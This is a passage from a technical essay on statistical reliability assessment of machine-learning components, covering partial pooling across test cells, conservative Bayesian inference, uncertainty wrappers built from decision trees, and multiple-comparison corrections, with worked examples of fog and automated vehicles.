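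The same check works for sparse cells. Suppose 20 cells with bad visibility have five tests each and a true miss rate of 60%, while the average over all cells is 35%. With a strength of 20, the pooled estimates for these cells average 40%. Three misses in five tests wouldn't be unusual in one cell. But in 100 new tests across the 20 cells, we would expect about 60 misses instead of the estimated 40, a gap of four standard deviations. An assessor should therefore group sparse cells by the reason for expecting a high miss rate, such as bad visibility, and test the pooled estimates on each group as a whole.

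Sometimes the assumption does little harm. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) supports hierarchical models for hospitals but acknowledges that they implicitly treat the death rate as independent of the number of patients. It adds that the relationship between the two is fairly weak for heart bypass surgery. So a model that is acceptable for one outcome can still be misleading for another.

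### How much cells differ

Even with many well-tested cells, the spread between them may not show how much fog differs from them. Suppose eight cells of ordinary weather have miss rates around 35%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The strength formula then gives about 185 imaginary trials, and the estimated miss rate for fog falls to 39%, although the detector missed 17 of the 22 people in fog. The more alike the ordinary conditions are, the more strongly the model pulls the fog estimate towards their average.

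If the assessor includes fog as a ninth cell when estimating the spread, the strength drops to about 11 and the fog estimate rises to 65%. The data can't show which calculation is right, because that depends on whether fog belongs to the same family of conditions as the others, as the exchangeability premise assumes.

### The cost of an underestimate

Hoff (2022) points out in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that the pooled estimate has the lowest squared error on average over all groups. If each percentage point of underestimation is penalized ten times as heavily as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is the value that the miss rate has a one-in-eleven probability of exceeding. For fog with a strength of 20, this raises the estimate from 57% to 67%. That is still below the observed 77%, because changing the penalty doesn't correct a wrong distribution.

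### The worst cell

Estimates that are accurate on average across cells can still be very inaccurate in the worst cell. Hoff shows this for pooled 95% intervals, in a case where the standard error of each group's own result equals the standard deviation between groups. The table uses his formula, and its left column gives the distance between the group's true value and the average over all groups.

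| Distance from the average, in standard deviations | How often the pooled interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 11% |

Averaged over all groups, the intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. But among 360 cells, the one with the highest true rate typically lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Its interval contains the true rate less than half the time, and when it misses, it is almost always too low. This happens even if the model is exactly right. Hoff notes that the outlying groups are often the ones people worry about most, such as counties with high radon levels.

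Pooling does help in estimating the failure rate of the cell that looks worst. With hundreds of sparse cells, the highest observed rate is probably due partly to bad luck, and shrinkage corrects for this. If the model is right, the pooled 95% interval for that cell still contains its true rate 95% of the time. An assessor can therefore use pooling to estimate how bad the worst-looking cell really is, but cannot rely on it to protect people in whichever cell is truly worst.

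Hoff recommends intervals that borrow information from other groups but still contain the true value 95% of the time in every group. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) developed the method. It tests each possible value of a group's average against that group's own data, and uses the other groups only to decide how each test divides its 5% error probability between results that are too high and results that are too low. On radon measurements from 916 houses in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones were 30% wider on average.

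This gain disappears for the upper confidence bound that a safety claim needs. Such a bound puts the whole 5% on one side, so there is nothing to divide between two sides, and the ordinary bound is already the tightest with this guarantee. Other cells therefore can't lower a cell's upper bound unless the assessor gives up the guarantee for that cell or assumes something about how the cells are related.

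### A cell without any tests

Suppose nobody has tested the detector in fog at night. The beta-binomial model, with a mean of 35% and a strength of 20, estimates a miss rate of 35% there and a 95% range from 16% to 57%. It gives the same estimate for any other untested cell, such as hail at noon.

Two detectors could have identical results in every tested cell, even if one works as well in fog at night as elsewhere and the other misses everybody there. Both would get an estimate of 35%, so the figure can't be evidence that either is safe in fog at night. A regression that combines the effects of fog and darkness would give a more sensible number, but it would also be the same for both detectors.

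One test changes little, as the single missed truck showed. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) notes that hierarchical models limit borrowing because the weight of a group's own data has a minimum. For the 22 people in fog, that weight is still 11% at a borrowing strength of 185, but it is zero for an untested cell, which has no data of its own.

### Improving the pooled estimate

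Defenders of pooling can reply that these objections apply to a crude model, and that a regression can include the known difficulty of fog. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) recommends this when group labels carry information. For example, patients who receive similar doses of a drug should have similar expected results. For fog, the regression could use visibility in metres. Exchangeability is then needed only for what the regression leaves unexplained (*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, 2012).

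George and colleagues improved the hospital model by letting the average death rate depend on the number of patients and on features such as nursing staff. They had thousands of hospitals from which to learn the effect of size. An assessor with a single fog cell can't separate the effect of fog from the peculiarities of that cell, and needs either more tests in fog or knowledge from outside the data. A regression model that draws the effects of fog and of a wet road surface from the same distribution also makes a strong assumption. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* warns that shrinking the effects of very different variables together, such as sex and region, requires a much stronger assumption than shrinking the effects of different levels of one variable.

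A second improvement is to use a *robust mixture prior*, which *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* describes as a combination of the usual prior and a vague one. The assessor might give 80% probability to the beta distribution from the other cells and 20% to the possibility that the cell is unrelated to them, in which case every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 17 misses in 22 tests, the probability that fog is unrelated rises from 20% to 81%, and the estimate is 72%, compared with 57% using the beta distribution alone. The mixture makes less difference when the cell has little data. For the single truck, it raises the estimate only from 37% to 45%.

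The assessor can also report an upper quantile instead of the mean. For the untested cell, the 95th percentile is 53% with the ordinary prior and 75% with the mixture, or 60% if the mixture's vague part gets a probability of 10% instead of 20%. These figures are more cautious, but for an untested cell the assessor's choice alone determines how cautious they are.

Pooled estimates are most defensible for deciding where to test next, because a wrong estimate then wastes some tests but doesn't lead anybody to approve a dangerous use. The assessor should rank the cells by an upper quantile, because ranking by the mean would move fog down the list. Pooling can also safely raise a cell's estimate. If a cell has no misses in five tests, its own rate is zero while the pooled estimate is 28%, and an assessor who uses the higher of the two loses little. Using other cells to lower a cell's estimate,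 however, requires all three premises.

### Sets of priors

An assessor can calculate with many priors, rather than defend one, and report the range of results. If the prior's mean miss rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50% and its strength from 5 to 100, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk ranges from 39% to 72%. Statisticians call this approach *imprecise probability*.

HIP-LLM, the method Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used to assess language models, shares information between cells through a hierarchy. Subdomains in the same domain, such as basic Python exercises and data-science problems, share a mean and a strength. The domains, here coding and reasoning, are independent, so failures in one don't change the estimate for the other. Users who doubt this independence can place two domains under a new common one. The mean has a beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, and the strength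 has a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, with parameters $c$ and $d$. The assessor gives a range for each of the four parameters. The software repeats the calculation for many combinations of values and reports the lowest and highest results for each subdomain, each domain and the whole model.

Translating beliefs into these ranges is error-prone. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, for whom they suggest $a$ from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But the average success rate is $a/(a+b)$, so these ranges allow a rate as low as 8/12, or 67%. This mistake is conservative, but a similar one could easily make the prior too optimistic.

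They also compared HIP-LLM with other methods on simulated data with a known true overall success rate of 58.6%. The data covered two domains with two subdomains each. Each subdomain had between 100 and 1,000 tests in one setting and ten times as many in the other. The errors in the estimated overall success rate, using the true operational profile, were as follows.

| Method | Error with 1,900 tests | Error with 19,000 tests |
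|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, uniform prior | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |
| Separate estimates, prior centred on the true rates | 0.0064 | 0.0066 |
| Partial pooling (HiBayES) | 0.0110 | 0.0069 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.0044 to 0.0122 | 0.0063 to 0.0076 |

With fewer tests, partial pooling had a slightly larger error than separate estimates, but this is weak evidence against pooling. The difference is 0.0032, while the 90% interval for the separate estimates extends about 0.029 on either side. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report no repetitions, so another random draw could reverse the order. Chance clearly affected these results, because the error of the separate estimates hardly fell with ten times as many tests, which should cut the typical error to about a third.

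The comparison also covers only the overall rate, but the main purpose of pooling is to improve estimates for single cells. The smallest subdomain had 100 tests, so none was really sparse. The results for the larger samples contain an error, since HIP-LLM's range of medians (0.578 to 0.580) lies outside its 90% interval (0.583 to 0.602).

The lower end of the 90% interval, 0.545 with fewer tests, is a better basis for a safety claim than the lowest median in HIP-LLM's range, 0.574. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend this median for cautious decisions, but under the prior that produces it, the true success rate is as likely to be below it as above it.

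### The least favourable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* also starts from a set of priors, but it gives only the result least favorable to the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this is useful after few or no failures, because the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior and an assessor can rarely justify every detail of one. It is easier to justify a limited statement such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000."

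Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Many priors agree with the assessor's 80% statement. The worst of them puts the 80% exactly at one in 10,000, because among the permitted good components this one is the least likely to pass all tests. It puts the other 20% just above one in 1,000, because a component there would violate the claim but has the best chance of passing anyway. After $n$ tests without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

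$$C=\frac{0.8\,(1-10^{-4})^n}{0.8\,(1-10^{-4})^n+0.2\,(1-10^{-3})^n}.$$

This probability is 80% before testing, 91% after 1,000 tests, and 95% after about 1,730. The earlier zero-failure rule, which uses no prior, requires about 3,000 tests. The reduction comes from the initial 80%, and an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3,270 tests. The worst prior is a cautious reading of the evidence behind the assessor's stated belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that this prior does not itself represent what the assessor believes.

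The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing one claim's worst prior for another claim gives results that are too optimistic. For example, after 100 tests without a failure, the prior just described gives an expected failure rate of 0.027%. Moving the 20% to a failure rate of about 1.1% fits the assessor's statement equally well, but gives an expected failure rate of 0.094%.

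### From a harder condition to an easier one

This method can also transfer evidence between conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated vehicle that drove in a city in winter without failure and will drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the failure rate is at most one per 10,000 scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The 90% is based on data about the conditions, such as the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. The claim is that the summer failure rate is at most one per 1,000 scenarios.

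According to the paper, 500 failure-free winter scenarios raise the guaranteed confidence above 80% before any summer tests. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Overall, 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones.

The published confidence values are higher than the stated beliefs justify. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the formula above gives 82.7%, and the prior that produces this value is consistent with the belief about the two seasons. With 1,000 winter scenarios as well, the following prior satisfies every stated belief and gives about 85% instead of 89.9%.

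| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |

Under this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 160 summer ones, so the low ratio is plausible even though the confidence values are not. More winter evidence can also reduce confidence. After 10,000 winter scenarios without failure and no summer tests, the same prior gives only 72% confidence, down from the initial 80%. This happens because the long record without failure makes perfect winter performance more likely, and this prior always pairs perfect winter performance with poor summer performance.

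The belief that the new condition is no worse than the old one would be false when going from clear days to fog, so thousands of clear-day tests can't support a claim about fog in this way. But tests in dense fog could support a claim about light mist if the assessor has good reason to consider mist easier for the component.

### When one failure can't be outweighed

A conservative calculation can be extremely strict once a failure occurs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override an automated vehicle and can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Before any operation, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails in at most about one in nine billion decisions, and is certain that its total failure rate isn't zero. The assessor wants to be 95% confident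 that the failure rate doesn't exceed a chosen limit.

Suppose the monitor works without failure long enough to reach 95% confidence and then raises one false alarm. The worst prior now puts all 90% on a monitor that sometimes misses dangers but never raises false alarms. That monitor can't have produced the false alarm, so Bayes' rule reduces its probability to zero. Only unreliable monitors remain, so no number of later successes can restore any confidence.

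This result comes from the assessor's beliefs, not the monitor's behaviour. If the assessor can also justify believing that each kind of failure has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$, confidence can recover slowly. After about $9\cdot10^{11}$ successes and one failure, it takes about $10^{13}$ further successes to return to 95% confidence. An analysis that counts failures without distinguishing their kinds needs about a thousand times fewer.

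Combining the two kinds of failure thus makes the result more optimistic, although each calculation uses its own worst prior. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar finding by Popov, that an analysis ignoring a vehicle's operating modes was not always more cautious than one that included them, even though it used conservative Bayesian inference. So merging fog with clear weather before looking for the worst prior doesn't guarantee a cautious result.

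Salako and Muhammad also examine doubts about whether the monitor's decisions are independent. If the assessor allows for some dependence, the guaranteed confidence first rises as successes accumulate and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure may only mean that the vehicle has been in easy conditions the whole time.

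## Choosing the cells by judgement or from data

All the methods so far start from a finished partition. Its cells can come from experts who list the conditions they consider important, from an algorithm that searches test results for conditions with many failures, or from cutting the input space into small pieces of equal size. The choice affects how many tests remain for estimating the failure rates, and whether a person can recognise the cells.

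### Cells from an expert list

Wiesbrock starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of what can occur in the operational design domain. For automated trains it includes tracks, signals, weather and other traffic, each with properties divided into a few classes, such as visibility from clear to foggy. Every real situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes, so the ontology defines a partition before any testing.

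The weights are harder to get than the cells. Suppose visibility depends on season, time of day and rainfall, and each of the four properties has four classes. A full table would need the probability of each visibility class for 64 combinations, or 192 numbers for visibility alone. Wiesbrock asks only for the frequency of each class on its own, which weather records show, and a short description of each dependency. The description can be a rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or a curve, such as the rise and fall of temperature over a day. Many joint distributions agree with the separate frequencies, and an algorithm picks the one that follows the descriptions most closely. If a dependency is weaker in reality than its description, a noise setting can loosen it.

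For example, suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 40% of the time (invented figures). If snow and temperature were independent, warm snow would occur 3% of the time. The rule against warm snow moves this 3% into cold weather, so it snows during 12.5% of the cold hours, while the totals for snow and cold stay the same.

Dependencies between conditions can matter a great deal. If fog is present 3% of the time and dawn or dusk makes up 10%, the cell for fog at dawn or dusk could have any weight from 0 to 3%. Assuming independence gives 0.3%. If a component fails on half the demands in this cell, the cell adds 0.15 percentage points to the component's overall failure rate under independence, but 1.5 points if fog occurs only at dawn and dusk. Wiesbrock suggests checking the described dependencies with correlation tests on real data, but there will be few records of a rare combination to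 test.

Because expert boundaries don't depend on test results, every test counts as evidence for the cell it falls in. But the boundaries may not match the component's behaviour. If "foggy" means visibility below one kilometre but a detector has trouble only below 100 metres, the cell mixes harmless haze with dangerous fog. A condition that no expert listed, such as dark clothing at night, has no cell of its own, so its effect is hidden within other cells.

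### Cells from a decision tree

An *uncertainty wrapper* is a program that surrounds a machine-learning model and attaches to each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. It derives its cell boundaries from data. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the idea, using traffic sign recognition as an example.

Engineers first list *quality factors*, which are conditions that may make the model's task harder, such as rain or a dirty lens, and decide how to measure each one. They then run the model on labelled examples and record which outputs are right. A standard algorithm uses these records to grow a decision tree. At each fork it tries different factors and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. The ends of the branches, called leaves, are the cells.

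A common measure of separation is the Gini index. If a split sends a share $s$ of the cases one way, and the failure rates on the two sides are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the index improves by

$$2s(1-s)(p_1-p_2)^2 .$$

The algorithm therefore favours splits that divide the cases evenly. For example, a day/night split with half the cases on each side and a 10-point difference in failure rates improves the index slightly more than splitting off fog that makes up 1% of cases and has a failure rate 50 points higher than the rest. A tree with few forks may not isolate the fog. Engineers can avoid this by including a larger share of bad weather in the training data than occurs in real use.

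The next step needs a second set of examples, the calibration set, which must resemble real use and must not have been used to grow the tree. The engineers prune leaves that contain too few calibration cases, which merges them with neighbouring leaves. For each remaining leaf, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate from its number of calibration cases and failures. In use, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound. A separate check, for example of the vehicle's GPS position, tests whether the model is being used within its intended scope.

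Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for four small neural networks that recognise types of white blood cell from laser measurements, one for lymphocytes and three for lymphocyte subtypes. The quality factors included signal strength and how densely similar measurements cluster in the same blood sample. They set the confidence level at 99% and pruned leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cases for lymphocytes, or 50 for the subtypes.

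These minimum sizes limit how low the wrapper's error bounds can be. At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is 2.3% for 200 cases without an error and 8.8% for 50. The lymphocyte network's published scores imply an error rate of about 0.5%, but the smallest permitted leaf would get a bound of at least 2.3% even if the network did much better there than average.

An exact bound is valid even for a small leaf, so it doesn't require a minimum leaf size. A minimum prevents uselessly high bounds, but it can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a fog leaf has 40 failures in 100 calibration cases and its neighbour has 19 failures in 1,900 (invented figures). Pruning to a minimum of 200 cases would merge them into one leaf with an observed failure rate of 3% and a bound of about 4%. Without pruning, the fog leaf would have a bound of just over 50%, which is high but far more useful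 in fog. It is therefore safer to keep a small leaf that has many failures.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, applied a wrapper to traffic-sign recognition. They added rain, haze, dirt, glare and other defects to photographs of signs, limited the tree to a depth of eight, and required 200 calibration cases per leaf and 99.9% confidence. Their second wrapper also used the sequence of images that a car takes while approaching a sign, with factors such as the share of earlier outputs that agree with the current majority vote. This wrapper reported its lowest bound, 0.72%, for 65.9% of the test cases, although the network alone misread 7.9% of the images.

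A bound this low requires at least 956 calibration images without an error, if the images are independent. Groß and colleagues found that errors within a sequence are strongly dependent, but they describe no correction for this in the bounds. If errors in the same sequence of ten images had a correlation of 0.5, a leaf's 200 images would be equivalent to only about 36 independent ones.

The blood-sample calibration set raises the same issue, since its 2.3 million measurements come from only 33 donors. If errors on measurements from the same donor had a correlation of just 0.001, the set would provide only as much evidence about the average error rate as about 32,500 independent measurements. All the donors were healthy, so the bounds may not hold for patients with the immune disorders that such tests help to diagnose.

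### Jumps at the boundaries

A tree's bounds change abruptly at its thresholds. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian 14.9 metres away, whose bound may be quite different from that of one at 15.1 metres. These jumps do not invalidate the bounds, which describe averages over leaves, but they mean that small measurement errors can cause large changes in a vehicle's behaviour.

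Gerber and colleagues tried several ways of smoothing the transitions. A random forest averages the results of many trees with different thresholds. A fuzzy tree sends a case near a threshold down both branches with partial weights, and a soft tree does the same with a smooth curve fitted to the data. They compared these methods on simulated pedestrians within 25 metres of a car, using about 1.2 million cases to grow the trees, 400,000 to calibrate them and 400,000 to evaluate them.

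| Method | Brier score | Part due to understated failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.122 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated failure probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The random forest had the best overall score, but about half of that score came from understating failure rates, which the single tree hardly did. This is likely because every case in a leaf of a single tree gets the same bound, which the calibration cases in that leaf support directly, whereas the forest's smoothed value combines several leaves and doesn't belong to any fixed group of calibration cases.

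In a safety argument, a smoother number does not justify this loss. An assessor could instead keep the single tree and use the higher of the two neighbouring bounds when a measurement lies within the sensor's error of a threshold. The bound still jumps at the threshold, but a small measurement error can no longer make it too low.

### Cells so small that each has one right answer

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* proposes a geometric partition, which Dong and colleagues later developed further. It relies on the assumption that inputs with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart. A cell narrower than this distance has only one correct label. Once an assessor knows that label, a computer can generate any number of inputs inside the cell and check the classifier's answers without anyone labelling them.

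In the toy problem with 62,500 cells, each input has one of two labels. The smallest distance between collected points with different labels was 0.004013, so the cells have sides of 0.004, which divides the unit square into 250 by 250 cells. By construction, no cell contains two of these points with different labels. If new data put both labels in one cell, the method sets that cell's failure rate to 100% as a precaution.

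Most of the difficulty lies in cells that contain no collected point. In these cells, the method takes the classifier's majority answer as the correct label, assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If there are two labels and the classifier is wrong on a share $q$ of the inputs in an empty cell, the estimated failure rate is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is zero when the classifier is wrong everywhere in the cell. The method therefore can't detect an untested region where the classifier fails consistently, which is the main danger in a cell without tests.

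This may explain part of a discrepancy in the results. The classifier was wrong on 1.8% of its test points, but the estimate of the toy problem's overall failure rate is 0.49%, and its upper bound rounds to the same figure. The paper attributes the lower estimate to the classifier's robustness to small changes in the input. The published bound also doesn't match the published variance of 0.000004, which gives a bound of 0.88% under the paper's formula, so either the variance column contains standard deviations or the calculation lacks a square root. Both bounds are well below the observed error rate.

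The full method becomes impossible as the number of input dimensions grows. With 250 divisions per dimension, a three-dimensional input has 15.6 million cells, and a ten-dimensional input has about $10^{24}$. Dong and colleagues also tested camera images from an underwater robot, each with 256 × 256 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Even with two divisions per value, the number of cells would have about 59,000 digits. Almost all the cells would stay empty, because few combinations of pixel values resemble an image a camera could take.

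The workaround is to compress each image into a few numbers, eight for the underwater images, and estimate the operational profile from these. The 2021 paper recommends testing only the cells with the largest shares of the profile, and it selected 170,000 cells for a set of handwritten digits and 23,000 for a set of small colour photographs. At the reported computing times, testing them takes about 20 and 43 hours respectively. The paper suggests counting the remaining cells as certain failures. This is safe, but if the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, the estimated overall failure rate can't fall below 1%.

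Dong and colleagues instead choose images at random from the collected data and test small regions around them. These regions don't form a partition, because they can overlap and don't cover inputs far from any collected image. The result can support a claim about the classifier's reliability under small disturbances of the collected images, but it provides no evidence about a kind of fog that nobody photographed.

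### The cost of searching

Looking through many cells makes chance results look like findings. Suppose 100 cells all have a failure rate of 1%, and each gets 100 tests. Any one cell has a 1.84% chance of showing four or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0184)^{100}\approx 84\%.$$

The ordinary 95% interval for four failures in 100 tests runs from 1.1% to 9.9% and excludes the true rate. An assessor who reports only this cell would present a weakness that doesn't exist.

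The opposite mistake, permitting operation only in the cells with the best records, is more dangerous because those cells may have done well by chance. If all 100 cells had a failure rate of 5%, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them passed all its tests. The usual zero-failure bound for that cell would be 3%, which is below its true failure rate.

A tree-growing algorithm searches far more than 100 possibilities. Suppose it can choose among 20 yes/no factors that are unrelated to failure and each divide the cases in half. At a fork with 400 cases and a true failure rate of 5%, the best-looking factor typically separates the cases into groups with observed rates of about 2.7% and 7.3%. The difference comes entirely from picking the best-looking of the 20 factors, and it grows further down the tree, where fewer cases remain. Experts can make the same mistake. If they notice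 dark clothing among the missed pedestrians and define a cell for it, they can't also use those misses to estimate the cell's failure rate.

One remedy is to draw the cells with one set of data and score them with another, the calibration set. If factors are irrelevant, the leaves they produce will show about the same failure rate in the calibration set. The two sets must not share related cases, which is why Jöckel and colleagues divided their data by donor and Gerber and colleagues by simulated sequence. Leaves can still be pruned by their number of calibration cases, because that rule doesn't use the failures. But if engineers change the factors after seeing disappointing bounds, they have used the calibration set to choose the cells and need a new one.

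Setting aside half of the tests to draw the cells doubles the zero-failure bounds on the failure rates, because only the other half count towards the bounds. A list of cells written by experts avoids this increase, as long as the experts don't consult the test results.

Choosing the cells from separate data also doesn't correct for picking the best or worst cell after scoring. Even if the 100 cells in the example had come from an expert list, the chance of a false alarm would still be 84%. The assessor can check whether a suspicious cell really is worse by testing it again with new cases. A claim about all the cells, or about whichever looks best, requires bounds that hold for all of them at once.

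The simplest way to get these is to divide the 5% error probability among the $K$ cells, as in the earlier example with 360 cells. This *Bonferroni* correction works whether or not the cells' results are independent, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate error probabilities. A claim that each cell's failure rate is at most $p$ then takes about

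$$n=\frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{p}$$

failure-free tests per cell. The table shows the exact numbers for $p=1\%$.

| Cells | Tests per cell, each bound at 95% | Tests per cell, all bounds together at 95% | Total for all bounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 299 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 299 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 360 | 299 | 884 | 318,240 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 1,215 | 12,150,000 |

For 100 cells, the correction multiplies the number of tests needed by about 2.5. The number per cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, so a fine partition needs more tests mainly because it has more cells. With 100 clean tests in each of the 100 cells, the correction raises the bounds from 3.0% to 7.3%.

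The confidence levels in the wrapper studies can already include such a correction. A tree with at most eight forks on any path has at most 256 leaves. At 99.9% confidence per leaf, as in the traffic sign study, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 26% with 256 leaves. At the 99.99% that Gerber and colleagues used, it would be at most 2.6% for a tree of the same size. The 99% in the blood-cell study is enough for 95% confidence in all the bounds together only if the tree has at most five leaves.

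Some claims don't need the correction. If each of the wrapper's bounds has a 1% chance of being too low, then on average at most 1% of demands fall in leaves whose bound is too low. That may be good enough for someone who sees the output on an ordinary demand, but not for a vehicle that acts only when the bound is low, because bounds that are low by luck will be overrepresented among the ones it relies on.

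A Bonferroni correction can replace the separate data, but then $K$ must include every cell that the search could have produced. With 20 yes/no factors and three forks on each path, there are 9,120 possible leaves, and the zero-failure bound for a leaf with $n$ tests would be about $12.1/n$. Growing the tree on half the data and correcting only for its eight actual leaves gives about $10.2/n$, so separate data give a slightly tighter bound here, and they also yield unbiased estimates of the failure rates.

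### Cells that nobody can name

A search may find a cell that has a reliable bound but that nobody can use. For example, a leaf might be defined by low image contrast, a sun less than 12 degrees above the horizon and disagreement among the last five outputs. A railway can't write this combination into a timetable, a regulator can hardly prohibit it, and an engineer may not know what to repair. The problem is worse for geometric cells in a compressed space, because the numbers that define them don't correspond to named conditions.

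Defenders of wrappers reply that their trees use only factors people can understand. Groß and colleagues stress that domain experts can check whether a tree's splits make sense. This is feasible because no path has more than eight forks, and the experts can remove a factor that has no plausible connection with failures. Smoothing makes these checks harder because a case then belongs to several leaves.

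A machine can also act on a leaf without anyone naming it. For example, a vehicle can slow down or ignore the output when the bound is high. For the blood tests, Jöckel and colleagues mark uncertain measurements in the plots specialists already use, to show them where the network is unreliable. They also add up the bounds on single measurements to get the lowest and highest plausible share of each cell type in the sample.

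This is a good reply for decisions made during operation, provided the system can measure the factors. In the pedestrian study, the weather values came from the simulator, but a real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. If the engineers calibrate the wrapper with those sensors' readings, the leaf bounds include the effect of misread conditions, as long as misreadings stay as frequent as they were in calibration.

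The reply doesn't work for decisions made in advance. Nobody knows tomorrow's image contrast or whether the next five outputs will disagree, so a limit on when and where a vehicle may operate must use conditions that people can name and forecast. An assessor could replace the leaf with the nearest such condition, perhaps low sun, but this creates a new cell. If the leaf has a failure rate of 20% and makes up a third of the demands under low sun, and the other demands fail 2% of the time, the low-sun cell has a failure rate of 8%. It needs its own tests, because the bound for the leaf doesn't apply to it.
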